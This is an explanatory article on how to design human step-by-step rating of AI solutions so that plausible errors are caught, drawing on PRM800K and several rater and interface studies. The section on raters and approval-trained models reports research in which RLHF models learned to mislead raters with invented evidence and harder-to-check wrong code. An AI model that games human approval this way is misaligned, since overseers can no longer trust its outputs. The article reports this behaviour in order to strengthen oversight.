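# Designing human step-by-step rating of AI reasoning so that plausible errors are caught

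## Step-level rating and how wrong steps get past raters

Language models usually write out their reasoning in steps before answering a problem in mathematics, science or logic. In step-level rating, a person judges the steps of such a solution one at a time, instead of only the final answer or the overall quality. Developers use the resulting labels to train models that score reasoning, and to build test sets that measure how well such models find mistakes. Both uses depend on the rater noticing when a step is wrong. Raters have trouble noticing plausible errors, which are wrong steps that read as correct to someone who does not check them.

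### What the labels are for

A reward model scores another model's output. An outcome reward model learns only from whether each solution reached the right answer, while a process reward model learns from labels on individual steps and scores each step. Developers can then sample many solutions to a problem and keep the one that scores best, or use the scores as the reward in further training. Checking final answers takes little effort, and a computer can do it wherever the right answer is known. But this check passes every solution that reaches the right answer through one or more wrong steps.

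PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released in 2023, is the founding example of step-level rating at scale. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), human raters labeled the steps of solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style mathematics problems. The training set holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A process reward model trained on these labels picked out a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent school and competition examinations, choosing among 100 solutions per question, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a simple majority vote over the answers. The models are long out of date, but the dataset still matters because OpenAI published the labels and documented how it collected them.

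Raters labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, and in the main phase of the project they stopped at the first negative step. A positive step is correct and moves the solution forward, and a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable. Lightman and colleagues define neutral in two ways. Their main text reserves it for ambiguous steps, such as one that is "subtly misleading" or a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. Their summary of the labelling instructions uses it for steps that are reasonable, correct and easy to verify but make no progress, and counts anything short of that as negative. A subtly misleading step is therefore neutral under the first definition and probably negative under the second, so the definitions are inconsistent on the steps where raters most need guidance.

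One solution in the dataset shows the difficulty raters faced. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The third step reads 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴. The first equality is wrong, because 2⁵·10⁴ is 320,000, but the second is correct. Every later step follows from this one, and the solution ends with 320,000, which is too large to be a factor of 200,000. The rater caught the mistake, but a reader who checked only that each line followed from the one before could have accepted most of the solution.

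Errors like this were common in PRM800K by design. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed raters what they call convincing wrong-answer solutions, which their best reward model at the time had scored highly despite their wrong final answers. They reasoned that labelling an error the model had missed would improve it more than labelling an obvious one. In simulations, selecting solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as selecting them at random. It also meant that raters spent most of their time on mistakes the reward model had failed to detect.

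Human labels are no longer the usual source of training data for process reward models. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) lists two cheaper substitutes: asking another AI model to judge each step, and estimating a step's quality from sampled continuations. *StepWiser* (2025) uses the second method. A model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes the step's value. This value drops after a real mistake, but it measures the chance of reaching the right answer, and a model can still get there from a wrong step. People still label steps when developers want an independent check. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test set for process reward models in science and logic, three annotators per solution looked for the first wrong step. For *GRACE* (2026), which tests whether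 reasoning stays faithful to a source text, annotators marked every step and explained each error they found. A labelling mistake in such a test set is worse than one in training data, because a model that correctly finds the error is then marked wrong.

### Misses, false alarms and how they add up

A miss is a flawed step or solution that the rater accepts, and a false alarm is a sound one that the rater marks as wrong. The two need to be counted separately because a rater can always reduce one by allowing more of the other.

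A false-flag rate that looks small for a single step grows quickly over a whole solution. If a rater wrongly flags each sound step with probability *f*, independently of the others, a sound solution of *n* steps gets at least one false flag with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At 3% per step, this happens to a sound ten-step solution about 26% of the time.

| False alarms per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
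|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 46% | 70% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 87% |

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, since a rater who misreads the problem may flag several steps for the same reason. The share of sound solutions wrongly flagged is therefore somewhat lower than it would be if false alarms were independent. Even so, to wrongly flag no more than 5% of sound ten-step solutions, a protocol has to keep false alarms to roughly 0.5% of steps.

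Plain accuracy is a poor measure of how well a rater does. In the main phase of PRM800K, only 13.2% of solutions ended in a correct answer, so a rater who rejected every solution unread would have agreed with the answer check about 87% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of flawed solutions caught and the share of sound solutions accepted, so the same rater would score 50%.

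Balanced accuracy still doesn't measure localisation, meaning whether a rater who notices an error also identifies the step it is in. Suppose a rater labels every step, catches 60% of wrong steps and has the 3% false-alarm rate above. If each solution has ten steps and one of them is wrong, this rater will flag something in about 70% of solutions. In one out of seven of those flagged solutions, the rater flags only sound steps. A solution-level score counts these as successes, but the labels train a process reward model to treat a good step as bad and a bad step as good.

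### Why plausible errors get through

Direct evidence about a protocol choice comes from experiments that vary that choice with human step raters and compare their performance. Evidence from other tasks, such as judging whole proofs or chatbot answers, or from AI judges is indirect. Direct evidence is scarce, largely because step labels are expensive. Lightman and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters in their controlled comparisons, which tested how to train reward models, not how to question raters. The evidence on why people miss plausible errors is also indirect.

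Raters miss wrong steps partly because people take good writing as a sign of good reasoning. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who evaluated AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and that fluent prose could hide factual mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues tested the effect of tone by giving each of 800 crowd workers one AI-written chain of reasoning about a moral scenario and asking whether it contained a factual or logical error. Rewriting a chain in a confident tone, with phrases such as "without doubt", cut the odds that a reader would flag an error by about two-fifths compared with neutral wording. The estimate pools flawed and clean chains, so some of the drop may be fewer false alarms. Readers' agreement with the chain's verdict hardly changed, which suggests that the confident wording made them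 check less without making them more convinced.

The same experiment shows that some errors are much harder to see than others. Park and colleagues planted three types of error in chains they had verified as clean. Readers flagged 69.0% of chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing premise or inference. They also flagged 15.5% of the clean chains. Their balanced accuracy was therefore about 77% for contradictions and 62% for omissions, where guessing would give 50%. Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences on the page, but to notice an omission they have to work out what should be there. The experiment used moral scenarios, which lack the firm right answers of mathematics, so the exact rates may not carry over to step raters.

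Studies of students reading proofs suggest the same, and proofs are closer to what step raters see. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight undergraduates about four short arguments for one theorem: if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3. Only one argument was a valid proof. The students' initial judgements were correct 46% of the time. They were good at spotting slips of notation, such as the equation n² = 9n². They did much worse with an argument that assumed n = 3m, which is what it had to prove, and so established at most the converse. Only two of the eight rejected it on first reading, and one student said she liked it and could "see it better than the rest". After rereading and some prompting from the interviewer, who was also their teacher, the students reached 81% overall, so most of them could find the faults once something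 made them look.

Where readers look may explain some of this. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians as they judged six purported proofs. The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae and the mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent about the same total time on the formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which carry most of the logic. The mathematicians also moved back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, as a reader would when checking how one line follows from another. Unlike the students, they reliably rejected the three proofs with clear mistakes.

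People also defer to a source that seems competent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI adviser. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. A step rater who never learns which labels were wrong is much like the participants without feedback. The parallel is loose because the adviser could argue back, and Jones and colleagues found a hint alone much less persuasive than a conversation.

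Reading a model's reasoning can itself make people defer to the model more. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people judged more AI answers to be correct when they could read the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI answers, 70% of which were right. Those who had supporting information from a language model caught far fewer of the wrong answers than those who had the source document. Step raters cannot avoid reading the reasoning, because it is what they are judging.

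### Raters and models trained on human approval

A model that learns from human approval may come to make more of the errors that people miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small models that are now several generations old. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually using an automatic score in place of human ratings. Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. For question answering, 35 raters hired through the freelance platform Upwork had three minutes to choose between two answers about a long passage, and saw the model's argument for one of them. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements.

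The training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed how often raters accepted wrong outputs:

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering, general preference reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

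Wrong outputs became harder to fault after training. The question-answering models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and their arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The wrong programs were more tangled, and some passed every test the rater wrote. Raters had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the passages in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

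A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the cause. They examined the code and found that the question-answering model had trained on passages cut so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the passage at all. Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound right but not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using the full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign that the model was gaming the reward. The gaming also did not return when they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, so the missing text cannot be the full explanation. In a reply printed with the critique's LessWrong version, Wen and colleagues stand by their claim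 and defend the set-up as a realistic picture of judges who lack the time to read long sources.

The dispute is about whether ordinary training produces misleading models. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and their objections do not undermine its finding that paid raters, working to a time limit and trying to be right, accepted well over half of the wrong answers from the trained question-answering models. For someone designing a rating protocol, that finding matters more than how the answers came to be so persuasive. It is still only indirect evidence about step-level rating, because the raters judged each output as a whole. Wen and colleagues leave open whether finer-grained feedback would work better. A rater who had to mark an argument sentence by sentence might have caught the invented quotation, or might still have accepted it.

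## What to mark: the first wrong step, every step or the whole solution

The designer of a rating protocol must first decide what raters will mark. In the simplest protocol, the rater gives a single verdict on the whole solution. In first-error marking, the rater reads the steps in order, names the earliest wrong one and stops. In the most detailed protocol, the rater labels every step, including those after an error.

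Raters marking a whole solution need to know whether they are judging the final answer or the soundness of every step. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions that three AI models had written to 79 hard physics questions. Of these, 154 reached the correct answer, but 24 of those contained a false step, so raters judging the reasoning as well should accept only 130. The gap is wider for proofs. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had mathematicians grade every step of 200 AI solutions to recent olympiad problems. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three models they tested, got more than half of its steps right but wrote only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72.

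A negative verdict on a whole solution also gives a reward model little information because, as Lightman and colleagues point out, most AI solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere. A label on the faulty step shows where the solution failed, which the model would otherwise have to infer.

### One solution under each unit

The choice of unit matters because one step can contain both a true claim and a false one, and a single false claim makes the step wrong. In the greatest-common-factor problem in the *PRM800K* repository, the third of the solution's 16 steps contains the factorisation 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴. Only the second equality holds, and the correct factorisation is 2⁶·5⁵.

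Steps 4 to 14 work out the prime factors of 20!. They don't use step 3, and all of them are true. The bad factorisation reappears only at the end, when step 15 gives the lower power of 2 as 9 instead of 6. Step 16 then correctly multiplies 512 by 625 to get 320,000, but the right answer is 40,000.

| Labelling unit | Steps 1–2 | Step 3 | Steps 4–14 | Steps 15–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-solution verdict | no label | no label | no label | no label; the solution as a whole is wrong |
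| First-error marking | sound | wrong | no label | no label |
| Every step, inherited errors count | sound | wrong | sound | wrong |
| Every step, inherited errors forgiven | sound | wrong | sound | sound |

The PRM800K rater scored the first two steps 0 (neutral) and the third −1 (negative). The rater also scored four alternative third steps proposed by the model. One repeated the mistake with an extra line of working and got −1. The other three, which only announced a method or stated a general fact about factorials, got 0. The record doesn't cover the 13 steps that follow.

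A missing label is easy to misread. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods for training process reward models tend to assume that every step after the first error is also wrong. Under that assumption, 11 true steps in this solution would be marked false.

### Why PRM800K stops at the first error

Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first error partly so that their main experiment would fairly compare training on step labels with training on whole-solution verdicts. For a correct solution, both kinds of label indicate that every step is correct. For a flawed one, both indicate that there is a mistake, and first-error marking adds only its position. Labels on later steps would have given step-level training a further advantage and made the comparison harder to interpret. This reason doesn't apply to most other labelling projects.

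Their other reason was that marking the first wrong step adds little work. They argue that a rater without an answer to check against has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct. This is true for a rater who reads in order and stops at the first mistake, but not for one who can reject the solution some other way. For example, a rater who sees that the final answer, 320,000, is too large can reject the 20! solution without finding the mistake in step 3.

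Problems in the first phase of the project also counted against more detailed labelling. Raters scored several alternatives at each step and could write their own if all of them were bad. The alternatives were often repetitive, and some solutions went through many reasonable steps while making hardly any progress. Lightman and colleagues found the process cumbersome, and this phase produced only about 5% of the final labels. They then switched to having raters label complete solutions written in advance.

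If raters stop at the first step they mark wrong, a false alarm ends the labelling before they reach the real error. At the 3% false-alarm rate used earlier, a rater has a 19% chance of stopping before a real error at step 8, and a 35% chance if the error is at step 15. A correct step is then marked wrong, and the real error gets no label. A rater who labels every step can make the same false alarm and still catch the error later.

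Stopping at the first error also loses information when a solution corrects itself, because the rater records the mistake but not the recovery. Newer reasoning models often try something, notice a problem and go back. Yang and colleagues counted words that signal this, such as "reconsider", in AI solutions. Solutions to grade-school problems averaged 2.5 of these words over about 7 steps, and solutions to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) averaged 12 over about 26 steps.

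To test whether this affects reward models, Yang and colleagues ran three of them on two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model writing the solution had made a mistake and then fixed it. The best reward model judged 98% of the first set and 88% of the second to be correct, while the figures for the weakest were 79% and 27%. Whether this drop is a fault depends on the purpose of the labels. A reward model should accept a repaired solution if it is meant to pick out right answers, but reject it if it is meant to certify every step.

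Yang and colleagues also measured what the later labels are worth in training. One reward model learned from labels on every step. Another learned from the same solutions cut off at the first error, and a third from the shortened solutions plus enough new ones to make up the number of labels. Each then chose the best of 64 sampled answers per problem:

| Training labels | MATH problems solved | AIME 2024 problems solved |
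|---|---|---|
| Every step | 79.2% | 23.3% |
| Up to the first error | 78.0% | 20.0% |
| Up to the first error, with extra solutions | 79.2% | 16.7% |

The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the largest gap in that column is two problems. On this evidence, labels after the first error are about as useful as the same number of labels on new solutions. An AI judge supplied all the labels, so the experiment doesn't show which kind takes people less effort. Someone who has already understood a problem may label the remaining steps quickly, or may find it tedious to work out what still follows after an error.

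### Rules that the guideline has to fix

Raters who agree about the mathematics can still label a step differently if the guideline doesn't define what counts as an error. Four kinds of step cause most of these disagreements.

**Steps that inherit an error.** Pandit and colleagues told their annotators to mark a step wrong if it relies in any way on an earlier wrong step, even when its own logic is fine. In their example, a solution claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. Annotators should mark both steps wrong, even though 3 + 5 is 8. The researchers took this strict standard from competitions, where a solution must be correct throughout to earn full marks.

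Under this rule, annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong. The detection rates that Pandit and colleagues report imply that 158 of the 200 solutions had at least one wrong step, so about 80% of the wrong labels fall after the first error. Some of these later steps contain new mistakes and others only repeat the effect of an earlier one, but the labels don't show which. The rule also adds work for raters, who must decide whether each later step uses the faulty result. In the 20! solution, they would have to see that steps 15 and 16 use it and steps 4 to 14 do not.

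Yang and colleagues apply much the same rule, marking a step wrong if it builds on an error, but they mark a step correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) judges a step's premise and conclusion separately. A wrong conclusion from a correct premise is a new reasoning error, and a wrong conclusion from a wrong premise is a compounded one. Step 16 of the 20! solution would count as compounded. This method separates new errors from inherited ones, but raters must make two judgements per step.

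First-error marking avoids most of the problem, because no step before the first error can have inherited one. The guideline must still make clear that "first" means earliest, not most damaging. In an example Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators, a problem states that a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution uses 2R. Step 7 contains a separate mistake, which determines the final number. The annotator should mark step 2. They chose this rule because deciding which error did the damage requires a second, less reliable judgement.

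Under Yeadon and colleagues' rules, trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but a false claim made along the way is. For example, the annotator marks nothing if a solution applies conservation of energy correctly and then abandons it, but if the solution applies the law incorrectly, the annotator marks that step even if nothing later depends on it.

The strictness of this rule largely determines how many flawed solutions with right answers a project finds. Yeadon and colleagues sorted their 24 such solutions by the error's role. In eight, the error was later corrected or occurred in an abandoned branch. In seven, it was in a side claim that the question did not ask about, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that did not change the requested result. Only the remaining two lacked a valid argument for their answer, so a rule that counted only errors that undermine the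 answer would have found two flawed solutions instead of 24.

A solution may appear to correct an error without doing so. Yang and colleagues print a geometry solution in which a chord cuts off an arc of 120° and a point C lies on that arc. The model gives the angle at C as 60°, writes "Wait, no", and then settles on 60° again. The correct angle is 120°, half of the 240° arc opposite C. A rater who took the second look as a sign of care would accept the error. Raters should count a correction only after checking the corrected claim.

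The two guidelines conflict on omitted justification. Yeadon and colleagues do not treat a plausible claim as an error merely because the solution leaves out the proof, but Pandit and colleagues require each result to have enough support. When a solution says that a second case follows "by a similar argument", their annotators must confirm that the argument carries over. In one olympiad solution, a model proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. The annotators marked the step wrong, but an AI judge that Pandit and colleagues examined had accepted it.

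Both policies suit their material. In an olympiad the proof is the answer, whereas the physics questions require a definite result and a competent solver may skip routine algebra. But the two projects label missing support differently, so a developer who pooled their labels would train a reward model on contradictory data. The stricter policy is also harder for raters to apply, since readers in Park and colleagues' experiment noticed missing premises and inferences far less often than contradictions.

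When a solution has a gap, there may be no text to mark, so Pandit and colleagues use a convention. If the whole proof omits a case, the annotator marks the last step, where the proof is presented as complete. If an intermediate result omits a case, the annotator marks the step that states the result and every later step that depends on it. Without such a convention, two raters could notice the same gap but mark different steps, and so appear to disagree.

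The first two steps of the 20! solution, both scored 0 (neutral), only restate the goal and propose to factor both numbers. Lightman and colleagues allowed neutral labels so that they could decide later whether to count them as positive or negative. Their two conflicting definitions of neutral undermine this plan, because if a harmless restatement and a subtly misleading claim both score 0, nobody can tell them apart later from the scores.

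It is cleaner to ask raters only whether a step is correct, and to ask separately whether it makes progress if that matters. Yeadon and colleagues treat a true but irrelevant statement as sound. Raters also need a "not sure" option, or they may use "neutral" to mean that. In PRM800K, raters could flag steps they did not know how to label, but they rarely did.

### How far raters agree on the step

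Even with careful definitions, people agree much better that a solution is wrong than on where it goes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues ran a pilot before their main study. The lead author annotated nine solutions as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently judged 18 other solutions, three for each of six questions. Pairwise agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators gave the same judgement:

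| Judgement | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 0.930 |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 0.859 |
| Which step is the first error? | 0.434 |
| Which step, counting neighbouring steps as agreement? | 0.643 |

The jump from 0.434 to 0.643 suggests that annotators often saw the same problem but marked it one step apart. Part of the rise comes from chance, though, because accepting neighbouring steps makes accidental matches more likely. When Yeadon and colleagues later scored AI judges with the same one-step tolerance, the accuracy expected from random placement rose more than the observed accuracy did. A project that accepts neighbouring steps should therefore compare its result with that of random marking.

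Annotators in the pilot also judged how coherent each solution was and what type of error it contained. Yeadon and colleagues dropped both fields as uninformative, since annotators gave the same coherence rating in 92.2% of 103 judgements and two categories of error accounted for 74.5% of 98. In discussion, exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement, which led them to add the rule on abandoned approaches. Six questions are too few to give precise rates, but they were enough to reveal these problems before the main labelling began.

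Agreement was much higher on an easier task. Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023) developed *GRACE*, a method for steering a model towards correct steps, unrelated to the 2026 test set of the same name. Two annotators looked for the first major mistake in 100 AI solutions to grade-school problems, with a reference solution beside them. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because of this result, a single annotator labelled all 400 solutions in the full evaluation.

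That kappa of 0.93 is not comparable with the pilot's pairwise agreement of 0.434, because only kappa corrects for chance agreement. Khalifa and colleagues also do not make clear whether their kappa measures agreement on where the mistake is or only on whether there is one. If it is only on whether there is one, the closest pilot figure is the pairwise agreement of 0.859. That would be a kappa of about 0.7 if errors were as common in the pilot solutions as in the main study, where 45% of solutions contained one.

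Major mistakes were also rare in the grade-school evaluation, appearing in only 5–9% of solutions. If the 100 solutions were similar, about seven had a mistake, and a single disagreement over whether a solution was flawed would give a kappa of about 0.93. A second would lower it to around 0.85. The result shows that two people can apply a simple definition to short, easy solutions, but it isn't evidence that they could do the same for long, difficult ones.

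### Whether naming the step helps raters catch errors

Requiring raters to name a wrong step could help them catch more errors by making them read more closely. The students in Selden and Selden's study, for instance, rejected more of the faulty proofs after rereading and questions made them look again. But the requirement could also lower detection, because a rater who senses that something is wrong but cannot find it may accept a solution they would have been able to reject if asked only whether the whole solution was correct.

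None of the projects described here tested whether the labelling unit affects how well people detect errors. Lightman and colleagues, Yeadon and colleagues, and Pandit and colleagues each had their raters use one labelling unit at a time and did not randomly assign raters to different units. The closest evidence comes from AI judges.

Pandit and colleagues had 23 AI judges, all now outdated, look for the first wrong step in a solution using two methods. The judge either gave the step's number directly or labelled every step, and the researchers then took the first one it marked wrong. A judge got credit for a flawed solution only if it picked the exact step. Labelling every step raised balanced accuracy for 19 of the 23 judges, and the researchers suggest that it makes a judge inspect each step more closely.

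The published scores, separated into flawed and sound solutions, suggest that much of the gain came instead from judges rejecting fewer sound solutions. Labelling every step raised the share of first errors found for ten judges and lowered it for thirteen. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the larger improvements in balanced accuracy, from 52% to 66%, because it accepted 81% of sound solutions instead of 52%. The share of first errors it found fell from 53% to 51%. Both methods required judges to locate the error, so the experiment does not show how they perform when they do not have to.

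There is better evidence that asking judges to name the wrong step exposes correct rejections made for the wrong reason. When GPT-5 labelled every step, it rejected 94% of the flawed solutions but identified the right first error in only 68%. In more than a quarter of its correct rejections, therefore, it had picked the wrong step. Yeadon and colleagues found a larger gap among eight AI judges that did not see the reference answer, which on average flagged 62% of flawed solutions and named the exact step in 26%.

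Some of these misplaced marks depend on how the wrong step is defined, since trained physicists often disagreed about which step it was. On 19 solutions where human annotators, AI annotators and the final label all agreed on the step, the judges' average rose from 26% to 38%. Clearer errors are also easier to find, so the rise is not due only to less ambiguity about the location. Most of the shortfall remained even on these solutions.

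The safest course is to ask human raters separately whether the solution contains an error and where the first one is. The designer can then score detection and localisation separately, and a rater who is sure there is an error but cannot locate it does not have to accept the solution or pick a step at random. Yeadon and colleagues' rules partly allow for this by letting annotators record a wrong answer with no clearly locatable error. For training data, marking the first error is a reasonable default when solutions are short and rarely include self-corrections. Labelling every step is more useful for long solutions that backtrack, provided that, before labelling starts, the guideline specifies how to treat inherited errors.

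## How the solution is displayed to the rater

A rater can see a solution as continuous text, as separate steps or as a diagram. The display affects how much the rater has to remember and look up to check a step. In the greatest-common-factor solution, for example, eleven unrelated steps separate the faulty factorisation in step 3 from its use in step 15.

Numbering the steps makes it clear which step each label applies to. Showing them one at a time keeps the rater's attention on the current step. If each quantity has its own colour wherever it appears, the rater can trace it back to the problem. A dependency graph draws a line from each result to the results that use it, so if step 15 used the result of step 3, a line would connect them directly.

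A graph of the steps shows which earlier result a step uses, but not whether that result is true. Hiding later steps also hides the final answer, and seeing that answer can help the rater notice a mistake.

### The same reasoning in four displays

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen et al., 2025) compared four displays of the same solutions. Its evidence is close to direct because participants had to identify the wrong step, but they were undergraduates, not working raters. The researchers recruited 129 students and kept 125, excluding four who were unusually fast or slow. Each student used one randomly assigned display to judge ten solutions to grade-school word problems, with no time limit. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing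 step or a confused unit.

The plain display showed the steps as ordinary paragraphs. The three interactive displays put the problem and a short summary of its quantities in a panel on the left and gave each variable its own colour. One showed the text a step at a time, with buttons to go forward and back. Another showed each step as a line of pseudo-code, and the third showed the solution as a graph.

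| Display | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Raters gave more accurate verdicts and located errors more accurately with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text. Verdict accuracy did not differ significantly among the interactive displays, and the time raters took did not differ significantly between any two displays.

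The verdict scores need careful interpretation because nine of the ten solutions were flawed, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than the graph group did. The scores do imply that students using the graph caught at least 84% of the flawed solutions and those reading plain text at most 82%, however they judged the sound one. They don't show whether students using the graph were also more likely to reject a sound solution, and each student saw only one, which gave about 31 such judgments per display. The localisation scores are better evidence that the graph helped students find errors, since general suspicion would not help anyone identify the flawed step.

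Zhou and colleagues also report the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for verdicts, localisation and time. Three different measures are very unlikely to produce identical values, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The result for time is the most doubtful, because no pair of displays differed significantly in time. The case for the interactive displays therefore depends on the separate comparisons with plain text, which are strong for the graph (p = 0.003 for verdicts and below 0.001 for localisation) and marginal for text shown one step at a time (p = 0.047 and 0.045).

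The experiment can't show which feature helped, because all three interactive displays had the side panel, the summary and the colours. These shared features may account for much of the gain. The summary plausibly helped because it lets a reader check a number without searching the problem again. In a real project, someone would have to verify the summary first, because it could contain the same misreading of the problem as the solution.

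The displays also did not differ significantly on any single type of error, but with about 31 judgements per type and display, only a very large difference would have been significant. It is therefore unclear whether a better display helps with missing steps, which readers in Park and colleagues' experiment found the hardest errors to notice.

### Highlighting by itself

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested highlighting without the other features in *HoT* and found that it made people miss more errors. They had 63 students judge AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with up to two minutes for each. Half the answers in the pool were wrong, and the models had made the errors themselves. One group saw coloured highlights that linked facts in the answer to facts in the question, and the other saw the same text without the colours.

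With highlights, students took an average of 47 seconds instead of 62 and accepted 84.5% of right answers, up from 78.8%. But they caught only 54.8% of wrong answers, down from 72.2%, so balanced accuracy fell from about 76% to 70%. At these rates, highlighting produces more correct verdicts overall only if at least three-quarters of the answers are right, and only 13% were in the main phase of PRM800K.

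This is probably because the same model wrote the answer and chose the highlights. A highlight shows that the answer mentions a fact from the question, but not that it uses the fact correctly. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to that of misleading citations, which make people trust an answer without checking the source.

Zhou and colleagues borrowed their colour coding from this work, yet their participants did better with it. Their displays also had a summary and step controls, and participants had no time limit. Participants may also have been more watchful because they saw so many flawed solutions. Neither experiment separates these influences. Until an experiment does, a protocol should leave out highlights chosen by a model, unless a trial on solutions with known errors shows that raters don't miss more errors with them.

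### Rewriting the reasoning

A designer can also ask a model to write its reasoning in a form that should be easier to check. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested this in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* with 50 participants recruited in university classes. They used different prompts to make GPT-5 write six versions of each solution, all shown as numbered steps. The problems covered arithmetic, logic and factual questions. In the error-finding task, each participant judged all six versions of the solution to one problem, some sound and some with a planted error.

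The simplest stepwise version was plain chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons step by step. Three others added structure: a plan before the working, a series of smaller questions, or a general template for that type of problem. The remaining two were a direct answer and a set of sampled solutions with a majority vote. The table gives results for the first four, counting "I cannot determine" as a flag.

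| Version | Sound solutions flagged | Flawed solutions flagged | Correct step, among those who named one | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain-of-thought | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 |
| Plan first | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 |
| Smaller questions | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 |
| Template | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 7 |

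Lim and colleagues conclude that plain reasoning is easier to check but that people prefer the structured versions. Their counts support only part of this. When asked which version made wrong steps easiest to detect, 16 participants chose plain reasoning and 6 chose the plan-first version. But the difference in false alarms between these two versions was only three judgements, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about four times in ten. The preference for structured versions was also slight, at 13 votes to 11.

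The gap in localisation between those two versions is much harder to explain by chance. This may be because a mistake in a plan reappears when the model carries out the plan, so a reader could reasonably mark either of two steps. The planted errors may also have been less clear in this version. None of the 12 participants who found the right step identified the type of error the researchers had planted.

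The experiment provides little evidence about misses, because participants flagged 92% to 96% of flawed solutions in every version. The task may have been easy partly because participants saw the same problem six times, so anyone who had read a sound solution could compare the others with it.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested a format that changed both the text and the display. A model wrote each step so that a reader could check it without the rest of the solution, and readers could click a step to see what it depended on. This made the model's output about three times as long. Each of 80 online participants judged four solutions to grade-school problems, two of them wrong because of the model's own mistakes. Participants rated the new format easier to use and more useful than ordinary chain-of-thought, but their verdicts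 were correct 62% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary text, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 13 of the 37 people using the new format recognised at least one of the two wrong solutions, compared with 24 of the 43 who read ordinary text. There is no sign that the format helped people catch errors, though the groups are too small to establish that it did harm.

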